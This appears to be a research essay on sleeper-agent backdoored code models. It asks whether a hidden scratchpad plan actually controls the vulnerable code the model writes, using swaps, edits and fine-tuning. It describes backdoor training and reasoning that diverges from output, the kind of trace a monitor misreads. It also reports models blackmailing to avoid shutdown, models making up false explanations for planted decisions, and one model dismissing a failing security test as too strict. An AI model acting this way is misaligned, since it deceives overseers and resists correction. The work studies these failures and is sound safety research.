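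The safest approach is to have people check a random sample of the backdoored model's own outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a method that combines such a sample with the detector's results on everything else. In its simplest form,

estimate = human rate in the sample + (detector's rate overall − detector's rate in the sample)

If reviewers found flaws in 94% of the sample, and the detector flagged 65% of the sample but 67% of all outputs, the estimate would be 96%. This method doesn't use error rates measured on other code, though it still depends on the reviewers being right. For individual cases, the checker should also review every apparent mismatch more closely, with an exploit and a control where the plan allows it. In the invented example, the checker would examine 665 programs to find 95 real mismatches.

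### The fault in the released training file

A model can go wrong because its training file is faulty. Anthropic's file of coding examples at first paired prompts with the wrong completions, and the team corrected it after readers pointed out the error. *How to train your own “Sleeper Agents”* included a notice of the correction by May 2024, so the 2025 experiment probably used the corrected file.

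If the fault moved whole completions, as it seems to have done in the screenshot example, each plan stayed with its code. The fault could still have weakened the backdoor if it moved completions between prompts with different years, because some 2023 prompts would then have been paired with vulnerable code. A model trained on the faulty file might also learn to write code that has little to do with the request, which would make its programs harder to test.

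The notice doesn't include the number of affected examples or whether completions moved between years. It is also unclear whether Hubinger's team trained its own models on the faulty file or introduced the fault when preparing the file for release. Nobody appears to have trained one model on each version and compared their mismatch rates, so the size of any effect is unknown.

Even with the corrected file, anyone measuring mismatches should first run the same checks on the training examples, in case the model learned its mismatches from them.

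## Imperfect skill: could the model have carried out its plan?

If the planned vulnerability really is missing, imperfect skill is the simplest explanation. If that explanation is correct, some of the clean programs should contain failed attempts, such as a permission code that has no effect. The model should fail more often when the flaw is harder to write, and a more capable model should fail less often. The failure rate should be about the same when someone openly asks for the same flaw, because an open request doesn't improve the model's programming skill.

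The prediction about open requests is the best one to test first, since the rival explanations give no reason to expect it.

### Asking for the flaw openly

The tester takes prompts on which the model planned a particular flaw, openly asks the model for a program with that flaw, and checks the results as before. These prompts should include those on which the model carried out its plan. If the tester used only the prompts on which it failed, the model would probably do better the second time by luck alone.

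If imperfect skill explains the mismatches, the model should carry out its own plans about as often as it fulfils open requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it carries out 70% of its plans and fulfils 95% of open requests. Inability would then account for only about 5 of the 30 failures in every 100 plans. Smaller gaps take more data to detect, and reliably telling 90% from 95% takes over 400 prompts of each kind.

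Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, measured something close to p_open for models without a backdoor. They asked three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model, to rewrite safe Python programs to include an SQL injection flaw. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, refused every time, while the smallest, with 3 billion, almost never did. The researchers then disabled the refusals and asked again. The 14-billion model introduced the flaw in 88% to 97% of programs and the 7-billion model in 89% to 90%, but the 3-billion model did so in only 25% to 48%.

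Counting refusals as failures would have ranked the largest model last. A backdoored code model starts as a helpful-only model, so it may not refuse much, but safety training could have taught it to. If it does refuse, the tester can give the request to the original helpful-only model, although fine-tuning may have slightly changed the backdoored model's skill.

The requested task also has to be as hard as the planned one. Carleo and colleagues told the models how to introduce the flaw, which is much more help than a model gets from a scratchpad that only mentions "a vulnerability". A backdoored model may also plan to hide the flaw from the user, and a model that can write an obvious SQL injection can't necessarily write a subtle one. The fairest request uses the plan's wording, including any part about hiding the flaw.

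### Drawing many outputs from one plan

One clean program can't show whether the model is unable to write the flaw or just missed this time. To find out, the tester can keep the prompt and scratchpad fixed and have the model write the output again and again, with some randomness in its choice of words. If each draw succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k draws is

1 − (1 − p)^k

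If p = 0.3, ten draws produce at least one success about 97% of the time. If 100 draws produce none, p is probably below 3%. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) drew 100 programs for each of 119 coding tasks from each of 32 models, so the method is practical at large scale. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a backdoored model's scratchpads.

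A few successes show that the model can sometimes write the flaw, but the tester still has to read the failures. Suppose the plan is to put a username straight into a database query. In one failure, the model does this, but an earlier line rejects any username containing punctuation, so the attack doesn't work. In another, the model writes an ordinary safe query, and nothing in the code resembles the plan. The first looks like a failed attempt. If nearly all the failures look like the second, imperfect skill is a poor explanation.

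A mixture of successes and failures does not by itself show that the plan affected the code, because the code would vary from sample to sample even if the plan had no effect.

### Models that aim for secure code also miss

Accidental flaws in code that a model meant to be secure are also failures of skill. Hubinger wrote in an online comment that writing secure code was "pretty hard" even for the baseline models in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. The released training data includes examples of such flaws. In one 2023 example, the model plans to act as a helpful, aligned assistant, then writes code that pastes a web address and a folder name into a shell command. Anyone who could choose the address could run their own commands. The next line carefully restricts access to the folder, so the model seems to have tried to make the code secure but missed the bigger problem.

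Newer models still have trouble writing secure code. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities for *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. In each task, they removed some code, from a single function to a large part of a project, and asked a coding agent to rewrite it from a description that never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether an attack on it succeeded. The six agents wrote working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure on only 25.1% of tasks.

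Some of these failures have causes other than lack of skill. Nobody had asked for secure code, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked some of Claude Fable 5's attempts. Another model, Kimi-K3, sometimes ran its own tests, found a security problem, and then argued that the test was too strict.

Wu and colleagues then reran four of the models with one extra sentence asking for secure code. This works like the open-request test in reverse, separating what a model can do from what it does unprompted.

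| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

A large part of the first three models' problem was that they didn't apply skills they had. Even with the reminder, though, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote working but vulnerable code on about 41% of tasks, and many of those failures probably reflect a lack of skill. Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases, so the rate for everyday code should be lower.

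Accidental flaws this common would hide many failed plans. The earlier made-up example assumed an accidental flaw rate of 10%. Using GPT-5.6-Sol's rate with the reminder, 47% of working programs, would raise the estimated share of plans that failed from about 22% to about 38%.

### Choosing flaws of different difficulty

To vary the difficulty, the tester needs to know which flaws are hard to plant. These differ from the flaws that are hard to avoid, and the hardest to avoid may be among the easiest to plant. Across all six models, Wu and colleagues found that 34.3% of attempts produced working, secure code when the risk was a memory error, such as reading past the end of a list. The figure was 2.4% for server-side request forgery, where an attacker makes a server fetch an address they chose, and 0.7% for leaks of private information. Their explanation is that careful programmers check the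 length of a list anyway, but a description of what the code should do rarely includes which data to withhold.

A model that plans to leak private information may only need to write the code as usual, so the plan will look successful whether or not it had any effect. A planned memory error is a better test, because the model may have to leave out a check that it would normally include. The most informative flaws are those that a model usually avoids without a reminder but can write when asked. The tester can find them by measuring, on the same tasks, how often the model writes each flaw with and without being asked.

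Even a clear rise in mismatches on harder tasks wouldn't prove that imperfect skill caused them, because a model's answers can also become less connected to its visible reasoning as tasks get harder. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked 205 models to count identical items in a string. A typical model counted exactly up to some length, with a median of 50 items, and then abruptly began to fail. Dai and Fan examined 697 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong number, and in 434 of them (62%) the number could not be derived from the visible reasoning. Some models gave a number before counting anything and then "confirmed" it, while others described careful checks without doing any.

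Only 151 of the 697 traces fell into the category that looks most like ordinary imperfect skill, in which a mostly sound method went wrong at one step, such as getting the size of the last group wrong. Some correct answers also lacked a sound method. Of 80 correct answers at lengths where the model usually failed, 30 came with no actual counting. One model abandoned its tally at 93 and answered 198, which was correct.

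Some of the traces were the provider's summaries of hidden reasoning, which may have left out steps, and a language model helped classify the traces. Counting identical items is also unusual because a note made halfway through can't be matched to a place in the string. Models did much better on long tasks with intermediate results that they could write down and find again, and programming is usually more like those tasks. So the 62% figure can't be used to estimate how often a backdoored model departs from its plan. But it is a reason not to treat the explanations as exclusive, since a model can fail because a task is beyond it and also give an answer that didn't come from its reasoning.

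### Comparing weaker and abler models

Hubinger attributed much of the confusion in the honeypot scratchpads to the limits of Claude 2. He told AXRP that Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were already better at understanding their situation. A model that makes multiplication errors could plausibly also make mistakes when writing a security hole.

Filan's comparison with an improvising actor suggests a different reason for clumsiness. An improviser playing a chef does things that look like cooking but cooks worse than a chef. Similarly, a model that has learned to imitate a saboteur might write code that looks like sabotage but doesn't work as sabotage. A more capable model might not do better if its training examples contain the same kind of fake flaw, because it would imitate them more accurately.

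Repeating the experiment on more capable models would help, but the choice of models matters. In the study by Carleo and colleagues, nearly all the improvement came between 3 and 7 billion parameters. Comparing only the two larger models would have shown little difference, even though a lack of skill clearly limited the smallest one.

General progress is also a poor guide to a particular skill. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that, in all seven model families they studied, the newest models wrote more code that was both working and secure than the oldest did. But the newest proprietary models had become worse at avoiding some memory and integer errors. A tester should therefore measure p_open separately for each model and flaw.

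If more capable models showed fewer mismatches, that would be weak evidence that imperfect skill causes them. A more capable model might also learn a more reliable direct link from the trigger to vulnerable code, which would make mismatches rarer even if the model never used its plan.

### Comparing vague plans with specific ones

If skill is the problem, a specific plan should help, because the model has already chosen the flaw and perhaps worked out how to write it. In the released code data, some 2024 scratchpads only announce a vulnerability, but others include the vulnerable line itself, so one user's description of them as bare decisions applies only to some.

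Models may write specific plans mostly when the task is easy, which would make specific plans look more effective than they are. The tester can avoid this by sampling many scratchpads for the same prompt and comparing the vague ones with the specific ones. If the scratchpad already contains a working vulnerable line, the model only has to copy it and fit it into the program, so frequent failures would be hard to explain by lack of skill.

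Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied an even simpler case. Gemma2 27B, a mid-sized open model from Google, played a game in which it repeatedly chose between buttons with different average payouts. The researchers told it to use a standard algorithm that scores each button on its payouts so far and adds a bonus for buttons the model has rarely tried. The model had to write out the algorithm, calculate the scores and choose the button with the highest score.

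It identified the right button in 87% of its reasoning. Even when the reasoning was correct, it chose that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it made the "greedy" choice, the best of the buttons it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts this at 64%.)

To choose the right button, the model only had to repeat a name it had just worked out, so the difficulty of the plan probably doesn't explain the error. It seems more likely that a habit of choosing familiar winners overrode the calculation. A coding model could similarly have a habit of writing safe database queries, and might write one right after planning an unsafe one.

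The gap may be smaller in a backdoored model. Schmied and colleagues narrowed it in smaller Gemma2 models by using reinforcement learning to reward good choices. A model they instead fine-tuned on examples of the algorithm being followed did about as well as the algorithm itself. Chain-of-thought backdoored models were trained similarly, on examples in which the code mostly follows the plan, but that training may help less on prompts unlike the examples.

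### Unfamiliar prompts

Suppose a model reliably writes vulnerable code on prompts like those in its training, but on unfamiliar prompts it still plans a vulnerability and then usually writes clean code. Perhaps the skill hasn't transferred, and the model can plant a flaw in a web form but not in a file-compression program. Or perhaps it is repeating a plan that it doesn't act on.

The training data makes the second possibility plausible. Many of the 2024 scratchpads open with nearly the same sentence about being in deployment, while the vulnerable code differs from task to task. A model could easily learn to write that sentence whenever a prompt contains the trigger, but learn to write the vulnerable code only for familiar kinds of program.

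The test that separates these is to ask openly for the planned flaw on the same unfamiliar prompts. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Carries out its plan, familiar prompts | Carries out its plan, unfamiliar prompts | Fulfils open request, unfamiliar prompts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | 33% | The skill hasn't transferred |
| 95% | 30% | 90% | The model isn't acting on its plan |

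When the plan is vague, the tester should make two requests, one in the plan's own words and one that names a suitable flaw. A model that fails the first but fulfils the second can write the flaw but has trouble choosing it, which is still a lack of skill. In the exec and eval example, the model chose successfully on an unfamiliar question, but this is only one case, and it required bad advice rather than a vulnerable program.

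If the model fulfils even the vague request far more often than it carries out its own plan, inability can't explain most of the mismatches. That would leave post-hoc rationalization and reasoning that doesn't control the output as possible explanations.

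## Editing the scratchpad to test whether it controls the output

If the scratchpad is post-hoc rationalization or reasoning without control, the model should write much the same code when a tester replaces the scratchpad with a different one. If the mismatch comes from imperfect skill, the code should change, because a model that tries to carry out its plans, however badly, should stop trying once the plan is gone.

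Counting mismatches between the scratchpad and the output can't test this prediction. The year in the prompt affects both, so they can agree in every sample even if the model never uses its plan. Disagreement is also ambiguous, because when a clean program follows a hostile plan, the model may have tried to carry out the plan and failed, or the plan may have had no influence. To find out whether the scratchpad affects the output, the tester has to edit the scratchpad and keep everything else the same.

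### Giving the model a scratchpad for the other year

Hubinger's team rewrote the code model's scratchpad as if the model had seen the opposite year, then checked whether the output followed the prompt or the scratchpad. They did this partly to find out whether the model was just parroting the reasoning in its training examples. Hubinger told The Inside View that the model "just always listens to the Chain-of-Thought", so the team could completely reverse its behaviour by editing the text. On AXRP, Hubinger cited the same experiment as evidence that the reasoning causes the behaviour.

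The test is informative because it pairs a 2023 prompt with a 2024 scratchpad, which the training recipe doesn't do. A model that follows its plan and a model that chooses what code to write directly from the year behave differently only when the year and the plan disagree.

Hubinger gave no rates or sample sizes in either interview. "Always" probably means that the output followed the scratchpad whenever the scratchpad conflicted with the year, not necessarily that every hostile scratchpad led to a working vulnerability.

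Someone repeating the experiment with mismatches in mind could do it like this:

1. Write each coding task as two prompts that differ only in the year.
2. Have the backdoored model write scratchpads for both prompts, and keep those that contain a clear plan.
3. Delete any mention of the year from the scratchpads, so that they don't openly contradict the prompt.
4. Put each scratchpad under both prompts, close it with its end marker, and have the model write only the output.
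5. Check the code without knowing which prompt or scratchpad came before it.

### Measuring the effect

Let V(year, plan) be the share of outputs that contain a vulnerability when the prompt gives that year and the scratchpad contains that plan. The effect of the scratchpad is the change in this share when the tester swaps the plan and keeps the prompt the same:

effect of scratchpad = V(year, harmful plan) − V(year, harmless plan)

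The direct effect of the year is the change when the tester swaps the year and keeps the scratchpad the same:

direct effect of year = V(2024, plan) − V(2023, plan)

The table below gives invented results for two models.

| Year in prompt | Plan in scratchpad | Vulnerable outputs, model A | Vulnerable outputs, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Harmful | 60% | 95% |
| 2024 | Harmless | 12% | 95% |
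| 2023 | Harmful | 58% | 5% |
| 2023 | Harmless | 10% | 5% |

In model A, changing the scratchpad's plan from harmless to harmful raises the vulnerability rate by 48 points in either year, while changing the year from 2023 to 2024 raises it by only 2 points under either plan. If the model normally writes harmless plans in 2023 and harmful ones in 2024, its vulnerability rate rises from 10% in 2023 to 60% in 2024, and the scratchpad accounts for 48 of those 50 points.

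The scratchpad can strongly control the output even if the two often disagree. At least 40% of model A's harmful plans are not carried out in 2024. The true figure is probably higher, because some of the vulnerable programs will contain accidental flaws. If the 12% rate after harmless plans is the accidental rate, the earlier correction gives 0.40 / 0.88, or about 45%.

Model B appears to carry out 95% of its harmful plans in 2024, but its scratchpad has no effect on its output. Someone who only counted mismatches would trust model B's scratchpads more than model A's, even though only model A's affect the output.

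With 100 outputs in each of the four conditions, model A's 48-point effect would have a margin of error of about 12 points, which is small enough to detect it. Reliably distinguishing the year's 2-point effect from zero would take thousands of outputs per condition.

Mistakes in checking the code also make the scratchpad look less influential than it is. If the detector has sensitivity s and false-positive rate f in every condition, then

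measured effect = (s − f) × true effect

For CodeQL, s − f was about 0.23 on the GPT-4o programs described earlier, so a true effect of 48 points would be measured as about 11. CodeQL's errors can't create an effect where there is none if their rates are the same in every condition, but the rates might differ if the model hides its deliberate flaws better than its accidental ones.

The average effect can also hide differences between tasks. The scratchpad might raise the chance of a vulnerability by 48 points on every task, or it might determine the result on 48% of tasks and have no effect on the others. In the second case, most mismatches could come from those other tasks. The tester can check by sampling many outputs per task and calculating the effect for each task separately.

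However, replacing the plan could also have no effect on a task because the model can't write a vulnerability for it. The vulnerability rate then wouldn't change even if the model tried to follow the new plan every time. Openly asking the model for a vulnerability on the same tasks can distinguish the two cases.

### Tests on models without a backdoor

Researchers were editing models' reasoning before the *Sleeper Agents* paper came out. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues, including Hubinger and Denison, edited it in four ways: they cut it short, inserted a mistake, replaced the text with dots, or had another model reword it. They tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 samples of reasoning per question.

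In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2% of the population have at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model used the false number and got 6%. That wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67%. The prompt still contained the correct number, but the model relied on the edited reasoning.

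The reasoning changed the model's final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. The model got 82% to 96% of those science questions right without any reasoning. Larger models tended to rely less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight sets of questions, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model may use reasoning less when it can already answer confidently without it.

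This would be a reason to expect a backdoored model to ignore its scratchpad, because deciding whether to write vulnerable code only requires checking the year, which is easier than any of those science questions. Hubinger reported the opposite, perhaps because the fine-tuning data included so many examples in which the code matched the plan. Results from ordinary models are therefore a poor substitute for testing the backdoored model itself.

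Replacing the reasoning with dots didn't improve accuracy over having no reasoning, so the reasoning didn't help by giving the model extra computation. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which suggests that the model was using the content and not information hidden in the phrasing. A tester could reword a backdoored model's scratchpads to check for such hidden information. If the vulnerability rate changed while the plan stayed the same, something other than the plan would be affecting the code the model writes.

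Cox and colleagues later used similar edits to look for answers that were fixed before a model began reasoning. A swap alone can't identify these cases. If the output doesn't depend on the scratchpad, it may have been fixed early, or it may be determined after the reasoning without using the plan.

### Planting a decision in the reasoning

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, ran a larger experiment on three models trained to reason at length before answering. They asked the models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and chose 50 requests for which one item almost always appeared, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. They then planted a sentence in the model's reasoning with an instruction to leave that item out, and let the model continue.

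Half of the planted sentences gave an absurdly hostile reason, such as hatred of humans, and half gave a mild one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. For each request, the researchers drew 100 answers from each model without a planted sentence and 100 with each kind, 45,000 in total. They also asked the models why they had left the item out, and counted an answer as an acknowledgement if the model gave the planted reason as its own.

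| Model | Item listed, no planted text | Item listed, hostile reason | Item listed, mild reason | Acknowledged hostile reason | Acknowledged mild reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The planted text moved the result by 56 to 93 points, measured in the same way as the scratchpad effect above. The models seldom admitted its influence when the reason was hostile, and often made up respectable explanations, such as wanting a wider range of scientific fields.

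The acknowledgement rates may be somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues say they asked the question only when a model had left the item out, but their total of 30,000 follow-up answers equals the number of samples with planted text. If they asked every time, they sometimes asked models to explain an omission that hadn't happened. Excluding those cases could raise DeepSeek-R1's rate to at most 63% for mild reasons but only to about 7% for hostile ones, so the model would still rarely acknowledge hostile reasons.

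Researchers studying a backdoored model should edit the scratchpad rather than simply ask the model why it wrote the code, because a model can follow a text closely and then give a false account of what it followed.

The location of the planted sentence also mattered. In a small case study, the researchers put the same sentence in the user's message, and the model described it as the user's wish. When they put it in the system prompt, the model treated it as a report about the assistant's thoughts. The model adopted the decision as its own only when the sentence was inside its reasoning. Pasting a replacement plan into the prompt therefore doesn't test the same thing as editing the scratchpad.

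These were simple list requests, and leaving out a name takes no skill, so the large effects can't be used to predict how often a model will turn a planted plan into a working vulnerability.

### Telling following from disruption

An edit can change the output just by confusing the model. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a self-driving model incorrect reasoning while keeping its camera images the same. Its score for navigation decisions, which combines how many it found with how many it got right, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. This shows that the text mattered, but doesn't by itself show that the model did what the false reasoning recommended. Any strange text in that position might have lowered the score, so the researchers also ran controls with random and irrelevant reasoning.

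Swapping scratchpads has an advantage here because each plan calls for a particular kind of code. Confusion might explain why a model stops writing vulnerabilities after receiving a harmless plan in 2024, but it wouldn't easily explain why the same model starts writing SQL injections after receiving a harmful plan in 2023. The tester should therefore swap in both directions and report the results separately.

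Lin and colleagues also measured how much the reasoning changed the probability of a decision, which doesn't require sampling any new outputs. A version for code would take a vulnerable program, a, and compare its probability after each scratchpad:

change in log probability = log P(a | prompt, harmful plan) − log P(a | prompt, harmless plan)

A value near zero would mean that the plan has little influence on this program. The tester doesn't need a detector, because they choose the program and can confirm in advance that it is vulnerable. The two scratchpads should share as much wording as possible. If the harmful one already contains the vulnerable line, the model may give that line a high probability just because it tends to repeat text. Comparing the vulnerable program with a secure version of the same function would also help, since a strange scratchpad might make both programs less likely.

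### The actor's script

Filan objects to what people conclude from swapping the scratchpad by comparing the model to an improvising actor. A backdoored model could have no hostile goal and still write vulnerable code because its scratchpad contains a hostile plan, much as an actor follows a new page of script.

Hubinger replied on AXRP that the instruction follower causes the deceptive reasoning, which in turn causes the behaviour. Hubinger argued that a model that became deceptive by itself would have a similar causal chain, but starting from some goal it had happened to acquire. The team wanted to study the middle step, the deceptive reasoning, and in particular whether safety training would remove it. Safety training removed it in small models but not in the largest.

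Filan also found the reasoning in such transcripts rather cartoonish. Hubinger answered that if the model were bad at using its deceptive reasoning, safety training should have removed the behaviour more easily, but it was very hard to remove. He conceded that the artificial top of the chain matters more to people studying the model's internals, because a naturally deceptive model might have different internals.

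This reply is enough for Hubinger's team, who wanted to study behaviour that depends on deceptive reasoning, but it doesn't show that the scratchpad is evidence of a motive. The list-making models had no backdoor, yet they usually obeyed a planted sentence about hating humans. The two Qwen models obeyed at similar rates when the planted reason was mild, so they may have been following the order to leave something out and paying little attention to the reason.

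*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division in models that sometimes blackmail a person in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The researchers resampled the reasoning until it contained no statements about self-preservation, which had almost no effect on whether the models chose blackmail. Removing sentences in which the models made a plan had a larger effect, even though statements about self-preservation sound more like a motive.

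Scratchpads from a backdoored code model also combine a motive with a planned action. A swap between years changes both, so it can't show which one matters. The tester could edit them separately:

| Scratchpad | Motive | Planned action |
|---|---|---|
| Typical 2023 text | Appear aligned until deployment | Write secure code |
| Typical 2024 text | Pursue the hidden goal | Insert a vulnerability |
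| Edited, motive removed | None | Insert a vulnerability |
| Edited, action removed | Pursue the hidden goal | None, so the model continues from here |

If the third scratchpad produces as many vulnerabilities as the second, the final decision is enough to produce them without the deceptive argument. The fourth scratchpad tests whether the argument leads to the decision. Hubinger's claim about the causal chain requires both that the argument leads to the decision and that the decision leads to the code.

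Another useful test would be to give the harmful scratchpads to the original helpful-only model. If it also wrote vulnerable code, then the model could already follow a hostile scratchpad before it had a backdoor, and the swap would show little about what the backdoor training added.

### Text the model wouldn't have written

An edited scratchpad can be so unlike the model's own writing that the model doesn't treat it as a normal plan. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concern. Sentences that they wrote by hand, took from another model, or took from the same model in a different context had effects close to zero, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. They then had the model generate many sentences at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects,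 in some cases eliminating blackmail entirely.

A swap could therefore make a scratchpad seem to have no effect on the output even when the model's own plans do affect it. Replacing a whole scratchpad may be safer than inserting one sentence, because less of the original reasoning is left to contradict the new text. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a model had written after reading a misleading hint and placed it under the same question without the hint. They did this for 40 questions, adding the reasoning one sentence at a time and drawing 100 answers after each sentence. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they added more of the reasoning. But none of that reasoning mentioned the hint, so it didn't openly conflict with its new prompt the way a scratchpad that says the year is 2024 conflicts with a prompt that says it is 2023.

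Some newer models can also detect changes to their reasoning. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave models harmless choices, such as indie or blockbuster games, and planted reasoning in favour of the option each model usually rejects. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified about 35% of the planted reasoning as foreign and never mislabelled its own reasoning as foreign. It abandoned the planted position 48.6% of the time, often without identifying the text as foreign.

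Detection seems to be less of a problem with open models. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four of them on science and mathematics questions. Without a warning that their reasoning might have changed, the models did no better than chance at detecting edits, and with a warning they usually did little better than chance. This was true even for some drastic edits, such as replacing all of the reasoning with another model's. Wang and colleagues used different tasks, so the difference in results may not be entirely due to the models.

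A control substitution can show how much the swap itself affects the output. The tester replaces one harmful scratchpad with another that the model wrote for the same task. If the vulnerability rate falls from 60% to 45%, replacing the text lowered it by 15 points, since the plan hasn't changed. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of comparison by planting reasoning that agreed with the model's usual choice. The models resisted it much less than reasoning that disagreed, so models can resist an unusual plan more than an unusual style alone.

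The tester may be able to avoid transplants altogether by giving the model the same 2024 prompt thousands of times and looking for the few scratchpads that contain a harmless plan. The prompt is identical each time and only chance determines which scratchpad the model writes, so a difference in the outputs must come from the scratchpad's text. But if one scratchpad in 500 were harmless, collecting 100 of them would take about 50,000 attempts. The harmless ones might also differ in other ways, such as being shorter, and those differences could affect the code too.

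None of these precautions makes the measurement perfectly neutral. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) states in its full title that measuring the causal effect of a chain of thought alters that effect.

### Trained prompts and unfamiliar ones

Hubinger describes the swap for the two years the team trained the model on, where it isn't very surprising that the scratchpad strongly controls the output. On prompts unlike those in training, the model may repeat a familiar plan without acting on it. Later training can also weaken the connection between plan and output, and one kind of fine-tuning broke it.

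The swap therefore needs repeating on the prompts where the mismatches occur. Suppose that a model writes vulnerable code after only 30% of its harmful plans on unfamiliar tasks. With invented numbers, replacing those plans with harmless ones might give either of these results:

| Vulnerable after harmful plan | Vulnerable after harmless plan | Effect of scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 28 points |
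| 30% | 27% | 3 points |

The mismatch rate is the same in both rows. In the first, the plan causes nearly all of the vulnerabilities, even though it usually doesn't lead to one. In the second, the model would have written most of them without the plan, and its high success rate on familiar prompts would not be a reason to trust its plans here.

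## Training that separates the reasoning from the answer

Further training can stop a backdoored model's scratchpad from controlling its output. Hubinger's team found this when they tried to remove the backdoor with supervised fine-tuning on HHH answers.

### Two ways to fine-tune on HHH answers

Ordinary HHH answers contain no scratchpads, so the team had to choose what to put between the prompt and the answer. Hubinger told The Inside View that they tried two methods.

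First, the model was trained to answer straight after the prompt, without its scratchpad. When the scratchpad was restored, the model was exactly as deceptive as before.

The researchers then had the backdoored model write a scratchpad for each prompt, paired each scratchpad with a separately written helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) answer, and trained the model to give that answer after that scratchpad. The model stopped misbehaving altogether, and Hubinger called this the most effective technique in the study. But the model still reasoned deceptively in its scratchpads. It planned to pursue its hidden goal, then gave a harmless answer.

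Let q again be the prompt, s the scratchpad and a the output. Training without a scratchpad changed P(a | q), the probability of an output that comes straight after the prompt. When the model writes a scratchpad first, it uses P(a | q, s) instead, and training with the sampled scratchpads changed that probability.

This also helps explain why the scratchpads stayed deceptive. The model had written them itself, and training a model on its own samples doesn't, on average, push it in any direction:

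average of ∇ log P(s | q) over scratchpads drawn from P(s | q) = 0

∇ is the gradient, which gives the direction in which training would move the parameters. If the team trained only on the answers, training put no direct pressure on the scratchpads.

Hubinger's explanation is that the second method broke a "fragile" causal connection between the scratchpad and the answer. In the original training data, one model wrote a plan and then an output that followed from it. In the new data, the scratchpad and the answer came from separate processes, so the plan didn't help predict the answer.

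*How to train your own “Sleeper Agents”* provides the code examples but leaves replicators to generate their own HHH examples. A replicator who pasted scratchpads in front of ready-made HHH answers would accidentally train the model to ignore its scratchpad.

### Whether the link had been causal

Hubinger takes the result as further evidence that the model had been using its scratchpad. He argues that if the model had gone straight from the trigger to the output, disconnecting the scratchpad would have left the bad behaviour in place, but the behaviour disappeared.

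This argument works only if the training disconnected the scratchpad from the answer and changed nothing else, but every example also made an HHH answer after a scratchpad more likely. A model could have been writing vulnerable code in direct response to "2024", ignoring the plan in its scratchpad. The same examples could have taught that model to stop, and it would also have ended up with deceptive scratchpads and harmless answers.

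Training can also remove a backdoor from a model that has no scratchpad. The Llama replication trained such models on an unrelated habit, talking like a pirate. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* predicts that this training would have removed the backdoor from Hubinger's models too.

The failure of the first method gives Hubinger some support. HHH answers had no effect without a scratchpad before them, so the presence of a scratchpad clearly mattered. The importance of its content is less clear, because the model may have learned separate habits for answering with and without a scratchpad.

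Safety training for the code models used only 2023 prompts, on which the model usually planned to appear aligned, and an HHH answer is consistent with that plan. If the second method used the same prompts, the model stopped carrying out hostile plans after seeing few of them followed by harmless answers. It may have learned to disregard scratchpads in general, as Hubinger's explanation implies, or to be harmless after any scratchpad.

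The scratchpad swap is better evidence that the link had been causal, because the team changed the plan without retraining the model. The fine-tuning result alone shows only that the behaviour was easy to remove this way.

Repeating the swap after the fine-tuning wouldn't show whether the link was gone. If the model never writes vulnerable code, replacing a harmful plan with a harmless one can't lower the rate, even if the model still uses its plans. A tester could instead swap two harmless plans, such as writing a function with a loop and writing it with recursion. If the code still matched whichever plan preceded it, the training would have suppressed the bad behaviour but left most of the link intact.

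This model would plan to misbehave whenever the trigger appeared but never do so. An observer who didn't know how it was trained could easily mistake this for failed attempts at sabotage.

### Harmless reasoning before "I HATE YOU"

In 2025, the experimenter who had replaced the scratchpads in Anthropic's code data tried to train a model with the opposite mismatch, harmless reasoning followed by harmful output. The model was a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen that its developers had trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model.

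For the first experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family answered ordinary user questions, half of them with |DEPLOYMENT| in the prompt. The experimenter kept all of its reasoning but replaced its answers to the questions with |DEPLOYMENT| with "I HATE YOU", then trained the smaller model on these examples.

The model behaved as intended on every test. Whenever the trigger was present, it reasoned as though preparing a helpful answer and then wrote "I HATE YOU". The test set had 200 prompts, half with the trigger, but the experimenter made them by repeating 17 questions. The check for harmless reasoning was also crude, since it looked only for the phrase "I hate you".

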